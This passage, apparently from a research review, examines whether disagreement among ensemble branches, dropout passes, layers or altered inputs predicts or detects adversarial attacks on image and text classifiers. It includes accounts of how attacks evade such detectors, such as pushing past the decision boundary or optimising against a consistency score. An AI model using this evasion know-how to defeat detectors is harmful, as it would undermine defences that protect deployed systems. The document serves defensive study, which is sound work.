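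An invented example shows how a disagreement score can look useful without adding anything. Of 1,000 inputs, 500 are attackable, and the table gives the number of these in each group.

| Inputs | High disagreement | Low disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| All | 250 of 350 (71%) | 250 of 650 (38%) |
| Half with the lower margins | 240 of 300 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Half with the higher margins | 10 of 50 (20%) | 90 of 450 (20%) |

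Within each half, an attack is equally likely to succeed whether or not the branches disagree, so disagreement adds no information once the margin is known. In the first row, attacks succeed nearly twice as often on high-disagreement inputs because 300 of those 350 inputs also have low margins. As a two-level score, disagreement has an AUROC of 0.65 over all inputs and 0.5 within each half, while knowing only which half an input belongs to gives 0.80.

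Two groups are too coarse. Inputs in the lower half still differ in their margins, and if those with the lowest margins also have the most disagreement, disagreement will seem to help even if it adds no information beyond the margin. One can use narrower groups, or fit two models that predict attack success, one from the margin alone and one from both the margin and disagreement, and compare them on held-out inputs. The earlier formula for parallel boundaries suggests also trying the margin divided by the spread of the branches' margins, since disagreement may be informative only relative to the margin.

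The test also needs many inputs, because high disagreement is rare among inputs with high margins. With the 50 such inputs in the example, the attack rate of 20% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a real difference of 10 points between the two groups. With ten times as many inputs, the standard error falls to about 2 points.

Disagreement has more room to help where the margin is a poor guide to the distance. Limiting how fast a network's output can change does not guarantee a useful margin. With L = 10, one image could have a distance of 0.1 and a margin of 0.9, and another a distance of 0.2 and a margin of 0.5. Both satisfy the Lipschitz bound, but the image with the larger margin is easier to attack. In two of the networks that Ngnawé and colleagues tested, the margin tracked the distance only weakly. They trained a small model on each network's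 internal features to estimate the distance, and its estimates correlated better with the measured distances than the margin did. The features therefore contained information about the distance that the margin had lost. Whether disagreement between branches would recover any of it is an open question.

### Ensemble disagreement and adversarial distance

Very few studies directly test whether disagreement predicts vulnerability. Only two stand out for relating disagreement on a clean input to how far an attacker must move that input to flip the prediction. Both were designed to study how typical or difficult images are, and used attacks as one of several measurements. Both used undefended networks, and neither tested whether disagreement improves on predictions made from the margin alone. There appears to be no published test of the link between disagreement and vulnerability in adversarially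 trained networks or text classifiers.

The more direct of the two is by Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*. They wanted to separate typical images from unusual ones in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and scored every image in five ways. Four of these matter here:

- Adversarial distance is the size of the smallest perturbation found by an attack, normally in the ℓ2 norm.
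- Ensemble agreement compares the predictions of several networks, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence averaged over all pairs.
- Confidence is the probability that each network gives its top class, averaged over the networks.
- Retraining stability measures how much a network's prediction on a training image changes after further training on a separate set of images that does not include it.

On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues compared eleven existing networks, including ResNet50 and VGG16. Adversarial distance correlated more strongly with ensemble agreement and confidence than with the other scores, so images on which the networks disagreed tended to be easier to attack. On the three smaller datasets, adversarial distance correlated most strongly with retraining stability. They suggest that this is because networks give most MNIST images a probability of at least 0.999, even those with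 wrong labels. When nearly all predictions are this confident, confidence and agreement are poor indicators of which images are further from the boundary.

The ImageNet result is the best direct evidence that disagreement is linked to vulnerability, but it corresponds only to the first row of the invented table. Agreement and confidence were the most strongly correlated pair of scores. This is partly unavoidable, because branches that all assign high probability to the same class cannot disagree much. Carlini and colleagues did not check whether agreement still predicts adversarial distance among images with the same confidence, so confidence could explain the whole link.

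Retraining stability is also a measure of disagreement, since it compares the predictions of two variants of one network. Carlini and colleagues give a plausible reason why it tracks adversarial distance so well. An attack measures how far the image has to move to cross the boundary, while retraining measures what happens to the image when the boundary moves. This resembles the earlier argument about noisy copies. Retraining stability is not a practical score for new inputs, though, because the first variant must already have trained on the image. To score test images, Carlini and colleagues trained the network on the test set and then trained it further on the original training set.

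Carlini and colleagues also found many exceptions to the general pattern. Models classified MNIST images of the digit 1 with very high confidence, but the images were easy to change into another class. The researchers also looked for what they call memorized exceptions, which are images in the top quarter for agreement and confidence but in the less typical half for three other measures. Two of these are the boundary measures, adversarial distance and retraining stability, and the third is a score based on training with privacy protection. In Fashion-MNIST, the memorized exceptions included images labeled "shirt" that looked more like dresses or shorts.

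About 10% of the 5,000 training images with the smallest adversarial distances met this definition. These roughly 500 images were among the easiest to attack, but ranking images by disagreement would have placed them among the safest. Other easily attacked images may also have had low disagreement, because the definition also requires an unusual privacy score. But networks agree more on images they have trained on, so the share could be lower on new images.

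### Disagreement between layers

A network's layers can also disagree with one another. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) measures this with prediction depth. Each layer's answer is the most common label among the 30 training images whose internal representations at that layer are most similar to the input image's. The prediction depth is the first layer from which every layer's answer matches the network's final answer.

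For example, suppose the votes at layers 0 to 5 are "dog", "cat", "dog", "cat", "cat" and "cat", and the network answers "cat". The prediction depth is 3. A large depth means that a fairly late layer still disagreed with the final answer. Prediction depth is therefore similar to the confusion score, but it uses labels instead of probabilities and ignores how many of the earlier layers disagreed.

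Baldock and colleagues found that images with a smaller prediction depth had larger adversarial distances. This means images were harder to attack when the network's prediction settled in an earlier layer. These images also had larger output margins, and when the researchers reduced a network's margins, its predictions settled only in the last layers. Prediction depth is therefore closely connected to the margin and may be another indirect measure of it.

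The same study found that separate networks disagreed more on images with greater prediction depth. Baldock and colleagues trained 25 ResNet18 networks on each dataset, measured the prediction depth of each test image in one of them, and checked how many of the other 24 gave their majority answer.

Together, the two results give a reason to expect that images on which separate networks disagree are easier to attack, but this link would have to be measured because the correlations alone do not imply it. If depth had a correlation of magnitude 0.7 with both disagreement and adversarial distance, the correlation between disagreement and distance could still be practically zero.

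### Training a detector to find attackable images

In *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, Raina and Gales tested directly whether vulnerability can be predicted, but they used a trained detector and the model's confidence, not disagreement. They used the thresholds given earlier, 0.05 for attackable images and 0.39 for robust ones, and measured how large a change was needed to flip each prediction with the one-step FGSM attack. A stronger attack might well flip some of the "robust" images with a smaller change.

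They wanted to predict which images were attackable for a wide ResNet that the detectors had never seen. They first attacked three other networks (a VGG, a ResNeXt and a DenseNet) on images that these networks had not trained on. For each of the three, they trained a small detector with one hidden layer to estimate the probability that an image was attackable from the network's internal features for that image. They trained separate detectors for robust images. To score a new image, they averaged the outputs of the three detectors.

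The comparison scores were the target network's own confidence and the average confidence of the other three networks. The table gives F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that are truly attackable or robust) and recall (the share of such images that are flagged). The PGD rows use distances measured with PGD and lower thresholds of 0.03 and 0.10, although the detectors were trained only on FGSM distances.

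| Images to find | Target's own confidence | Other networks' confidence | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, attackable, FGSM | 0.693 | 0.681 | 0.683 |
| CIFAR-100, attackable, FGSM | 0.845 | 0.851 | 0.874 |
| CIFAR-10, robust, FGSM | 0.501 | 0.502 | 0.435 |
| CIFAR-100, robust, FGSM | 0.134 | 0.161 | 0.385 |
| CIFAR-10, attackable, PGD | 0.694 | 0.776 | 0.797 |
| CIFAR-100, attackable, PGD | 0.886 | 0.882 | 0.907 |
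| CIFAR-10, robust, PGD | 0.195 | 0.291 | 0.146 |
| CIFAR-100, robust, PGD | 0.088 | 0.114 | 0.307 |

A high F1 is easier to reach when many images are attackable. If a share p of the images is attackable, flagging every image gives a precision of p, a recall of 1, and therefore an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.68 for p = 0.52. The differences within each row are more informative. The detector was slightly better than confidence at finding attackable images in three of the four cases. It was much better at finding robust images on CIFAR-100, but worse on CIFAR-10.

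Raina and Gales designed the detectors to find images that are attackable, or robust, on all four networks, and the detectors did better on this task. For images that were robust on every CIFAR-100 network under FGSM, the detector's F1 was 0.565, compared with 0.074 for the other networks' confidence and 0.026 for the target network's own confidence. Raina and Gales conclude that uncertainty is an inadequate substitute for distance to the decision boundary. This seems right for undefended networks, at least for picking out the images that are hardest to attack.

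Raina and Gales also tried to find images that were attackable on the wide ResNet but on none of the other three networks, and no score had an F1 above 0.018. Images attackable only on the wide ResNet can have made up no more than about 1% of the test set, because flagging every image would otherwise have given a higher F1. Nearly every image that was attackable on the wide ResNet was therefore attackable on at least one other network. Branches with the same weaknesses may well agree on such images, which would make disagreement a less reliable warning sign.

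In detecting attackable CIFAR-10 images under PGD, the other networks' average confidence achieved an F1 of 0.776, compared with 0.694 for the target's own confidence. Predictions from several networks can therefore provide information about an image's vulnerability that the target's confidence does not. Raina and Gales could have used the same outputs to compute how much the three networks disagree, but they did not test this.

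The rankings carried over well between attacks on images. Raina and Gales ranked images by the size of the perturbation needed, and the ranking under FGSM had a correlation of at least 0.82 with the ranking under each of five other attacks. They also used the detector in adversarial training, where attacking only the 40% of images it rated most attackable gave robustness gains competitive with attacking all of them.

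### Text classifiers

Distance is harder to measure for text, because an attacker has to replace whole words and the new sentence should keep the old one's meaning. In *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, Raina and Gales (2023) repeated their experiment on classifiers of film reviews and tweets. They used an attack called TextFooler, which swaps words for close synonyms, and measured how far each swap moved the text's representation in a model of sentence meaning and in a model of word meaning. They counted a text as attackable if a distance below 0.15 was enough to flip its class, and as robust if it took more than 0.35.

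The detectors were trained on three language models, BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, and tested on a fourth, Electra. Confidence predicted attackability less well than it had for images. At identifying attackable film reviews, Electra's own confidence had an F1 of 0.244 and the detector had 0.461. For tweets, the scores were 0.457 and 0.516.

The detector was no longer useful for finding attackable texts under another attack, BAE, which uses a language model to choose the replacement words. At identifying film reviews that were attackable on all the models, the detector and both confidence scores all had an F1 of 0.555. Three quite different methods are unlikely to match this closely by chance. Most likely, none of them could do better than flagging every review, which would give this F1 if 38% of the reviews were attackable.

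Which texts are easy to attack depends heavily on which of the two attacks is used. Raina and Gales ranked the texts by the distance each attack needed, and the correlation between the two rankings was between 0.03 and 0.17. They attribute this low correlation to the rules each attack follows. A review might have a close synonym that TextFooler can use but no replacement that BAE would generate, or the reverse. With normal settings, each of four attacks fooled the classifiers on 61% to 85% of correctly classified film reviews, but at least one of the four succeeded on 96% to 98%.

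A test of disagreement on text would therefore have to specify the attacks carefully, because a score could appear to predict vulnerability when it only predicts which texts TextFooler can flip. If any successful attack counts, almost every input to an undefended text classifier is attackable, as with undefended image classifiers, so the test has to rank inputs by distance.

### Stability under activation noise

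Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, developed a way to get varied predictions from one trained network, by adding random noise to its internal activations. The image and the weights stay the same. After each layer applies its non-linear function φ to its inputs z, the method adds normally distributed noise ξ, scaled by σ:

a′ = φ(z) + σξ

Each forward pass with new noise gives one prediction, much like a pass with a new dropout mask. Ren and colleagues gradually raise σ and record the escape noise, the smallest σ at which the network predicts the original class in no more than half of the passes. In one of their examples, at σ = 0.2, the network still mostly predicted "horse" for a typical photo of a horse but had begun to predict "bird" or "airplane" for an unusual one.

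For ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, escape noise correlated strongly with two existing measures. An image's consistency score is the share of networks that classify it correctly, among those not trained on it. Its memorization score measures how much a network's chance of classifying it correctly depends on having trained on it. Images with large escape noise had high consistency and low memorization. Escape noise also fell steadily as the share of training images with random labels grew. Measuring escape noise requires only one network, whereas the other two measures require training many.

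These comparisons concern how typical an image is and don't measure attack success. Escape noise also may not rank images by d(x). Suppose the margin responds linearly to the noise and there is only one rival class. The noise is as likely to raise the margin as to lower it, so more than half of the passes return the original class, however strong the noise. The escape noise would then be infinite even for an image right next to the boundary.

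With more classes, disagreement also depends on how many rivals are close. Suppose one image has nine rivals that are all 1 logit behind, and each logit gets independent noise. The original class then wins only half of the passes when the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.7. If another image has one rival 1 logit behind and the rest far away, its original class wins more than half of the passes at any noise level. An attacker needs to raise only one rival above the original class, so if the gradients are similar, both images are equally easy to attack. Real networks respond non-linearly, which changes the exact numbers, but equally vulnerable images can still show different amounts of disagreement.

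Ren and colleagues also point out that changing the image can produce only some of the possible changes in the activations, while noise can push them in any direction. An image's label could therefore change under activation noise that no attacker could reproduce by altering pixels. The label could also stay the same under random noise but flip under a small, carefully chosen change, as Sutton and colleagues showed for noise in the image itself.

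### Predicting disagreement from a single network

Running many networks to measure disagreement takes a lot of compute, so it would help if one network were enough to predict it. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* with large pretrained image models such as CLIP and DINOv2. For each model, they found the 50 images in a reference set that it represents most similarly to the input. They then measured agreement by how many of these neighbours the models shared, rather than by comparing predicted labels. If CLIP shares 20 of its 50 neighbours with one model and 10 with another, its agreement score is the average of 0.4 and 0.2, or 0.3.

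They then trained a small network to predict this score from one model's representation of the input. On ImageNet, predicted and measured agreement had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.77, depending on the models. CLIP's representation even predicted how much three other models agreed with one another, with a correlation of 0.58. The predictions were less accurate on other kinds of images, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.66 across nine other datasets and 0.39 on ImageNet images with the heaviest random noise.

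Disagreement is therefore partly a property of the input, and one model's features can reveal it. This is consistent with Baldock and colleagues' finding that an image's depth in one network predicted how much the others agreed. Estimating disagreement this way also takes little more computation than calculating the margin. Once the model had processed the image, the prediction took about 5 milliseconds, compared with 21 for the faster of two ways to search for the neighbours directly.

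Ma and colleagues did not measure attack success, and they found only a weak link between disagreement and ordinary errors. For classifiers built on CLIP's features, they compared disagreement with the Brier score, the squared distance between a classifier's predicted probabilities and the correct answer. The average Kendall correlation over nine datasets was 0.18 for measured disagreement and 0.21 for predicted disagreement. At 0.18, disagreement puts about 59% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Attacking the same images would directly test whether disagreement predicts vulnerability, because one could compare predicted disagreement with the same CLIP-based classifier's margin as predictors of attack success.

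## Whether disagreement shows that an input has already been attacked

Most experiments on disagreement and attacks test whether disagreement can detect an attack, not whether it can predict vulnerability. The detector receives only the image being checked, without the original for comparison.

### How far the attack goes past the boundary

The earlier model of parallel boundaries shows why the result depends on where the attack stops. Suppose again that the positions of the branches' boundaries are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. An untouched image lies 0.2 from the combined boundary, and an attacker moves it straight towards that boundary and then past it.

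| Length of the perturbation | Position of the image | Branches giving the minority label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 before the boundary | 2.3% |
| 0.15 | 0.05 before | 31% |
| 0.2 | on the boundary | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.05 past | 31% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 past | 2.3% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 past | 0.003% |

Disagreement peaks at the boundary and then falls. An alarm set at 10% disagreement would catch attacks that stop less than about 0.13 past the boundary, but an attacker only needs a perturbation of 0.33 instead of 0.2 to avoid it. At 0.6, the branches agree on the wrong class more firmly than they agreed on the right one before the attack.

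The model assumes that the attack carries the image across every branch's boundary. If the attacker targets only some of the branches, the others may keep their original answer however far the attack goes, and the disagreement would remain.

### Dropout variance

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues tested both stopping points in an early experiment, *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017). They ran each image through a network 50 times with dropout switched on and used the variance of the predictions as the score. One of their attacks was the basic iterative method, which is essentially PGD without the random start. They ran one version that stopped as soon as the label changed and another that continued for a fixed number of steps, well past that point. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 length of the perturbation was 0.48 for the first and 2.14 for the second.

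They also measured density, which is how close an image's features in the last hidden layer are to those of training images in the predicted class. The table shows how often each quantity changed in the expected direction when they attacked a correctly classified image. The last column is the AUROC of a detector that combines the two.

| Attack | MNIST: variance rose | CIFAR-10: variance rose | CIFAR-10: density fell | CIFAR-10: AUROC, combined |
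|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 74.7% | 70.1% | 0.72 |
| Iterative, stops at the boundary | 99.2% | 83.4% | 76.4% | 0.81 |
| Iterative, continues | 60.7% | 4.0% | 98.8% | 0.95 |
| JSMA (changes a few pixels a lot) | 98.7% | 93.5% | 91.5% | 0.92 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 98.5% | 92.9% | 92.4% | 0.92 |

The two iterative attacks on CIFAR-10 closely match the expected pattern. Variance rose for 83.4% of images when the attack stopped at the boundary, but for only 4.0% when it continued past it. The size of the perturbation alone does not explain this difference, because random noise of the same size as the continued attack's perturbation left the variance higher than that attack did in about 96% of cases.

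The combined detector nevertheless had its highest CIFAR-10 AUROC on the longer attack, where variance usually fell. The drop in density probably explains most of that result, because density fell for nearly every image. The longer attack made the dropout passes agree on the wrong class but left the image's features unlike those of real images in that class. The combined detector's high AUROC is therefore not evidence that disagreement detects the attack. The detector also learned from images attacked with the same methods as the test images, so it might do worse against a new attack.

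The percentages in the table compare each attacked image with its own original, but a real detector does not have the original. Suppose three clean images have variances of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.20, and an attack raises them to 0.02, 0.06 and 0.21. The variance rises in every case, but the AUROC is only 6/9, or 0.67, because the clean images' variances differ from one another by more than the attack raises them.

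### Mutual information and confident gaps

Smith and Gal asked whether mutual information detects attacks better than the entropy of the averaged prediction. They took a ResNet trained on ImageNet, added dropout near its output, retrained the last layers to distinguish cats from dogs, and ran each image through the network 20 times. The negative cases were clean photographs and copies with random noise. The table gives the results at the smaller of their two ℓ∞ budgets. The momentum attack is iterative, and each step partly continues in the direction of the previous ones.

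| Attack | Attacks that changed the label | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 90% | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Momentum iterative method | 92% | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| One-step gradient attack | 56% | 0.43 | 0.56 |

The iterative attacks made the network more confident, so attacked images had lower entropy than clean ones. Mutual information can rise even while entropy falls. Suppose two passes both give "cat" 0.75 on a slightly ambiguous clean photo. The entropy is 0.56 nats and the mutual information is 0. If the passes give "dog" 0.99 and 0.85 after an attack, the entropy falls to 0.28 nats and the mutual information rises to 0.04.

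But an AUROC of 0.73 is modest. Treating low entropy as the sign of an attack would have given 0.93 for the basic iterative method and 0.95 for the momentum method, both higher than mutual information achieved. As with confidence, how well a reversed rule works depends on the attack, and this one would have reached only 0.57 on the one-step attack. Mutual information did not reliably detect the one-step attack either. When Smith and Gal counted only the images whose label had changed, its AUROC fell from 0.56 to 0.50.

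This experiment does not support their conclusion that dropout networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones. At the same budget, the two iterative attacks changed the label for 90% and 92% of images with dropout on, and for 76% and 74% with it off. Dropout also lowered this network's ordinary accuracy, which may partly explain the higher rates.

A separate experiment on MNIST supports the idea that mutual information is insensitive to ordinary ambiguity. Smith and Gal blended pairs of digits in two ways. Averaging the pixels gives two faint digits on top of each other, which looks unlike anything in the training data. Blending them in an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, gives a plausible digit between the two. Entropy rose for both kinds of blend, while mutual information peaked only for the pixel averages.

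Smith and Gal also found a weakness of dropout using the autoencoder. It compressed each digit to two numbers, so they could reconstruct an image from every point in a two-dimensional space and measure the mutual information there. Some regions far from the training data gave meaningless images that the network classified confidently, one of them as a "2", with almost no disagreement between passes. An attack that reaches such a region would not raise the disagreement score.

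Smith and Gal attribute these gaps to all dropout passes varying around one trained solution. Pooling the passes of several dropout networks, each trained from different random weights, visibly reduced the gaps on the map. They did not test whether this pooled ensemble detects attacks better.

### Altered copies of the network

Wang and colleagues tested how well their label change rate detects attacks. They made the altered copies in four ways:

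- Gaussian fuzzing replaces some weights with random values drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the layer's weights.
- Weight shuffling rearranges the weights of selected units.
- Neuron switching exchanges the weights of units within a layer.
- Activation inversion multiplies the weights of selected units by −1.

They kept only copies with at least 90% of the original network's accuracy. The table gives results for a GoogLeNet classifier on CIFAR-10 with activation inversion. The label change rates are for copies with 0.3% of the units altered. The last column gives results for an earlier method from the same group, which keeps the network fixed and makes random changes to the image.

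| Images | Average label change rate | AUROC, altering the network | AUROC, altering the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched, correctly classified | 2.2% | – | – |
| FGSM | 14.1% | 0.896 | 0.910 |
| FGSM built on a substitute network | 10.4% | 0.874 | 0.925 |
| JSMA | 28.7% | 0.973 | 0.875 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 19.8% | 0.926 | 0.839 |
| DeepFool | 30.8% | 0.974 | – |
| Untouched, misclassified | 18.0% | 0.919 | 0.915 |

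According to Wang and colleagues, the rates are high because attacks are designed to change images as little as possible. The attacked images therefore end up near the boundary, and a slight change to the network moves the boundary across them. The results fit this explanation, since DeepFool, which searches for the nearest point on the boundary, gave a higher rate than any other attack, including FGSM, which takes one large step without checking where the boundary is.

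None of these attacks kept trying to raise confidence after the label had changed. A longer attack like the one Feinman and colleagues ran should leave the image far from the boundary, where few copies would change the label, so these AUROCs of around 0.9 probably do not carry over to PGD.

Changing the network worked better than changing the image against JSMA and Carlini and Wagner's attack, but worse against both versions of FGSM. Wang and colleagues also compared their method with the combined detector from Feinman and colleagues, but the AUROCs they list for it are identical to those in the original paper and apparently come from there. Feinman and colleagues used a different network and counted noisy images among the negative cases, so this comparison is unreliable.

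With the sequential test described earlier, activation inversion caught 96.4% of adversarial images on MNIST, using 74 copies on average. On CIFAR-10 it caught 90.6% with 86 copies, but also flagged 26% of correctly classified clean images. Neuron switching had a lower false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10, about 15%, but caught only 57% of adversarial images and needed 303 copies. If the copies are made in advance, a decision takes less than a tenth of a second.

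### Agreement between layers

Lee (2019), in *Library network, a possible path to explainable neural networks*, compared predictions from different layers of one network. For each layer, he built a library of the activation patterns that the training images produce, leaving out patterns too similar to those already stored. He linked the stored patterns to the network's own answers. For a new image, he looked up the most similar patterns in each library to get that layer's probability for every class.

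The consistency score is the average cosine similarity between the probability lists of all pairs of layers, and a low score is the sign of an attack. For two classes, the lists (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) have a similarity of 0.99, while (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.35.

For each dataset, Lee tested this on 200 clean images and 200 images attacked with 40 steps of PGD. On CIFAR-10, using a 44-layer ResNet divided into five blocks, the AUROC was generally above 0.7. With so few images, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.03. He did not compare the score with confidence or with any other detector.

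The result is interesting mainly because PGD pushes inputs well past the decision boundary, where dropout passes usually agree again. Layers may behave differently from dropout passes because PGD changes the image to alter the final output, and its objective doesn't require the earlier layers to support the new class. In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan reported that attacks on a network's final output left the predictions of its earlier layers largely intact, which fits this explanation. This reason to expect disagreement no longer holds if the attacker also targets the earlier layers.

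### Consistency across altered images

Kalita and Singh's October 2026 study gives the most detailed account of when such scores add information beyond confidence. It alters the image rather than comparing branches, so its numbers are only indirect evidence about branches.

The six alterations are a rotation of 2°, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, slight random noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. The consistency score is

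C = ½S + ½(1 − D)

where S is the share of the six copies that keep the original label and D is the average absolute change in the top class's probability. If five of the six keep the label and confidence changes by 0.10 on average, C is ½ × 0.83 + ½ × 0.90 = 0.87. The score has a blind spot in D, which is zero if the prediction changes from 90% "cat" to 90% "dog". S does register the new label.

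**When consistency can help.** Whether an alteration changes the label depends on the margin and on how far the alteration moves the logits. The clean output already contains the margin, so any new information must come from the movement. Write z for the clean logits, Δ₁ to Δ₆ for the movements, and Z = 1 if the prediction is correct. Kalita and Singh prove that if the movements are independent of Z once z is known, then

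P(Z = 1 | z, S, D) = P(Z = 1 | z)

In that case, no score that includes consistency can rank mistakes better than the best score based on the clean logits alone.

For example, suppose 100 images have identical logits, and the network is right about 80 and wrong about 20. If blurring changes the predicted label for 10% of both groups, it flips 8 correct predictions and 2 wrong ones. Mistakes make up 20% of the flipped images, the same share as among all 100, so the test adds no information. If blurring instead flips 10% of the correct predictions and 50% of the wrong ones, 10 of the 18 flipped images are mistakes, or 56%.

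Kalita and Singh checked the condition by sorting images into ten groups by margin and testing whether the size of the movement separated correct from wrong predictions within each group. Over 84 runs on clean images, the AUROC was 0.515, practically chance. Consistency is therefore a poor way to find ordinary mistakes, especially since it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute as confidence.

The same reasoning applies to attack detection if Z records whether the image has been attacked, and to branches if Δ records how far each branch's logits are from the average. Disagreement can then add information only if attacked and clean images with the same combined output differ in how far apart their branches' logits are.

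**When confidence is unreliable.** The condition should fail when something has distorted the clean output, and random noise in the image is a mild example. When Kalita and Singh added heavy noise to CIFAR-10 images, confidence exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points on average, and consistency was better than the margin at detecting mistakes. Blur alone was the most useful alteration, with an AUROC of 0.878 against 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise.

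This advantage was hard to use in practice. Adding consistency to confidence raised the AUROC by 0.13 with a combination fitted on labelled examples of the same corruption, but by only 0.009 with one fitted on clean images.

Before running the attacks, Kalita and Singh predicted that consistency would detect attacked images better than confidence, and it did so in all 42 runs at each budget. The runs used ten-step PGD on the 14 undefended networks mentioned earlier. The table compares the AUROCs already given for confidence with those of the other scores.

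| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Consistency, all six alterations | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Consistency, random noise only | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Distance of the features from the training classes | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Movement of the features under the six alterations | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Consistency became less effective as the budget grew, as expected if a larger budget lets the attack go further past the boundary. This is clearest in the row for random noise, where attacked images at 8/255 were more stable than clean ones in about 94% of pairs. The useful signal must therefore come from the other alterations, some of which, such as blur and JPEG compression, can partly undo the attack.

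The best score measured how far the features in the last hidden layer moved under the same six alterations, and its AUROC was at least 0.89 at every budget. Some of what an attack changes is therefore visible in the features but not in the labels and confidences. This suggests that comparing branches' predictions may also discard useful information. Comparing the features of separately trained branches would be harder, though, because their units do not correspond.

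**When the attack takes the score into account.** Kalita and Singh then gave PGD a second aim. As well as raising the loss on the true label, it had to keep the new prediction stable under the six alterations:

objective = loss on the true label − λ × (average instability)

The weight λ sets how much stability matters to the attacker, and setting λ = 0 gives an ordinary attack. The table gives the results for four of the networks.

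| Budget | λ | Attacks that succeed | AUROC, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

With λ = 5, attacked images were more stable than clean ones, but the attack rarely changed the prediction. Kalita and Singh conclude that this attacker can fool the network or keep the image stable, but rarely both. The very low AUROCs seem to come mostly from failed attacks, which leave images that the network still classifies correctly and very consistently.

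The rows for λ = 1 are more worrying for a defender. At 8/255, 86% of attacks succeeded and the AUROC was 0.67. If the scores of clean and attacked images were normally distributed with the same spread, a detector with this AUROC would catch only about 15% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The real distributions may differ, but most successful attacks would probably go unnoticed. Kalita and Singh tried only one form of this attack, with 20 steps, and do not claim that their score makes a network robust.

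The study also gives a method for certifying that none of the six alterations will change an image's label, though the guarantee does not cover attacks. The method measures the largest movement of each image's logits on a set of unlabelled images, multiplies it by √2, and takes a high percentile of the results as a threshold. It then certifies any new image whose margin is above the threshold. With the permitted error set at 5%, the method certified 23% of images, and only 0.02% of all images were certified and then changed label.

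The guarantee assumes that the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, which an attacked image does not. PGD also tends to produce large margins, so an attacked image could receive a certificate. Even if that certificate were valid, it would show only that mild alterations do not change the wrong answer.

### What else raises the score

An alarm shows that the predictions disagree, but it doesn't show that an attacker caused the disagreement. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, disagreement detected ordinary mistakes on untouched images with an AUROC of 0.919, about as high as for Carlini and Wagner's attack. They count these alarms as successes because they define misclassified images as adversarial, but for someone who wants to know whether an attack has taken place, these are false alarms.

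The reported false-alarm rate of 26% covers only images that the network classifies correctly, but the network misclassifies 9.5% of clean test images. If the detector flags these as often as it flags adversarial images in general, it raises an alarm on about 32% of all clean images.

Unfamiliar images have a similar effect. Kalita and Singh's consistency score separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.841, and from CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 0.844. Both figures are slightly higher than the score's best result against PGD. Training branches to disagree on unusual inputs could make alarms from unfamiliar images more frequent.

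*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (January 2026) uses an ensemble-based metric to separate adversarial examples that exploit fragile but predictive patterns from those that don't. The metric applies to images already known to be adversarial, so it neither detects attacks nor predicts vulnerability, but the distinction could matter for detection. If separately trained networks rely on the same fragile patterns, attacks that exploit those patterns may leave the networks in agreement. A single AUROC for a mixture of attacks could then hide a kind that the detector usually misses.

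### How many alarms are real

The usefulness of an alarm depends on how common attacks are, which AUROC does not take into account. Suppose a detector catches 80% of attacked inputs, has a false-alarm rate of 5%, and receives a million inputs, of which one in a thousand is attacked. It would correctly flag 800 attacked inputs and wrongly flag 49,950 clean ones, so only about 1.6% of its alarms would be correct.

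| | Attacked | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 800 | 49,950 |
| No alarm | 200 | 949,050 |

Only 800 of the 50,750 alarms, about 1.6%, are real. Catching every attack would raise this to 2.0%, because almost all the alarms come from clean inputs. If one input in ten were attacked, 64% of the alarms would be real.

The example is also more favourable than most of the results above. If both groups' scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, catching 80% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5% requires an AUROC of about 0.96. Under the same assumption, the consistency score, with its AUROC of 0.83, would catch about 38% of attacks at that false-alarm rate.

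A detector that catches 80% of attacks would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.08% for half its alarms to be real at one attack per thousand inputs. Setting a threshold for that rate takes far more than the 1,000 clean images used in the earlier example, because on average fewer than one of them would exceed it. A stricter threshold would also catch fewer attacks. A false-alarm rate of 5% may still be acceptable if the response to an alarm is quick, such as running a second classifier, but not if a person has to inspect each of the 50,750 flagged inputs.

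## Training branches to disagree

A disagreement score cannot detect an attack that makes every branch predict the same wrong class. Several methods are designed to prevent this by training the branches to respond differently to altered images.

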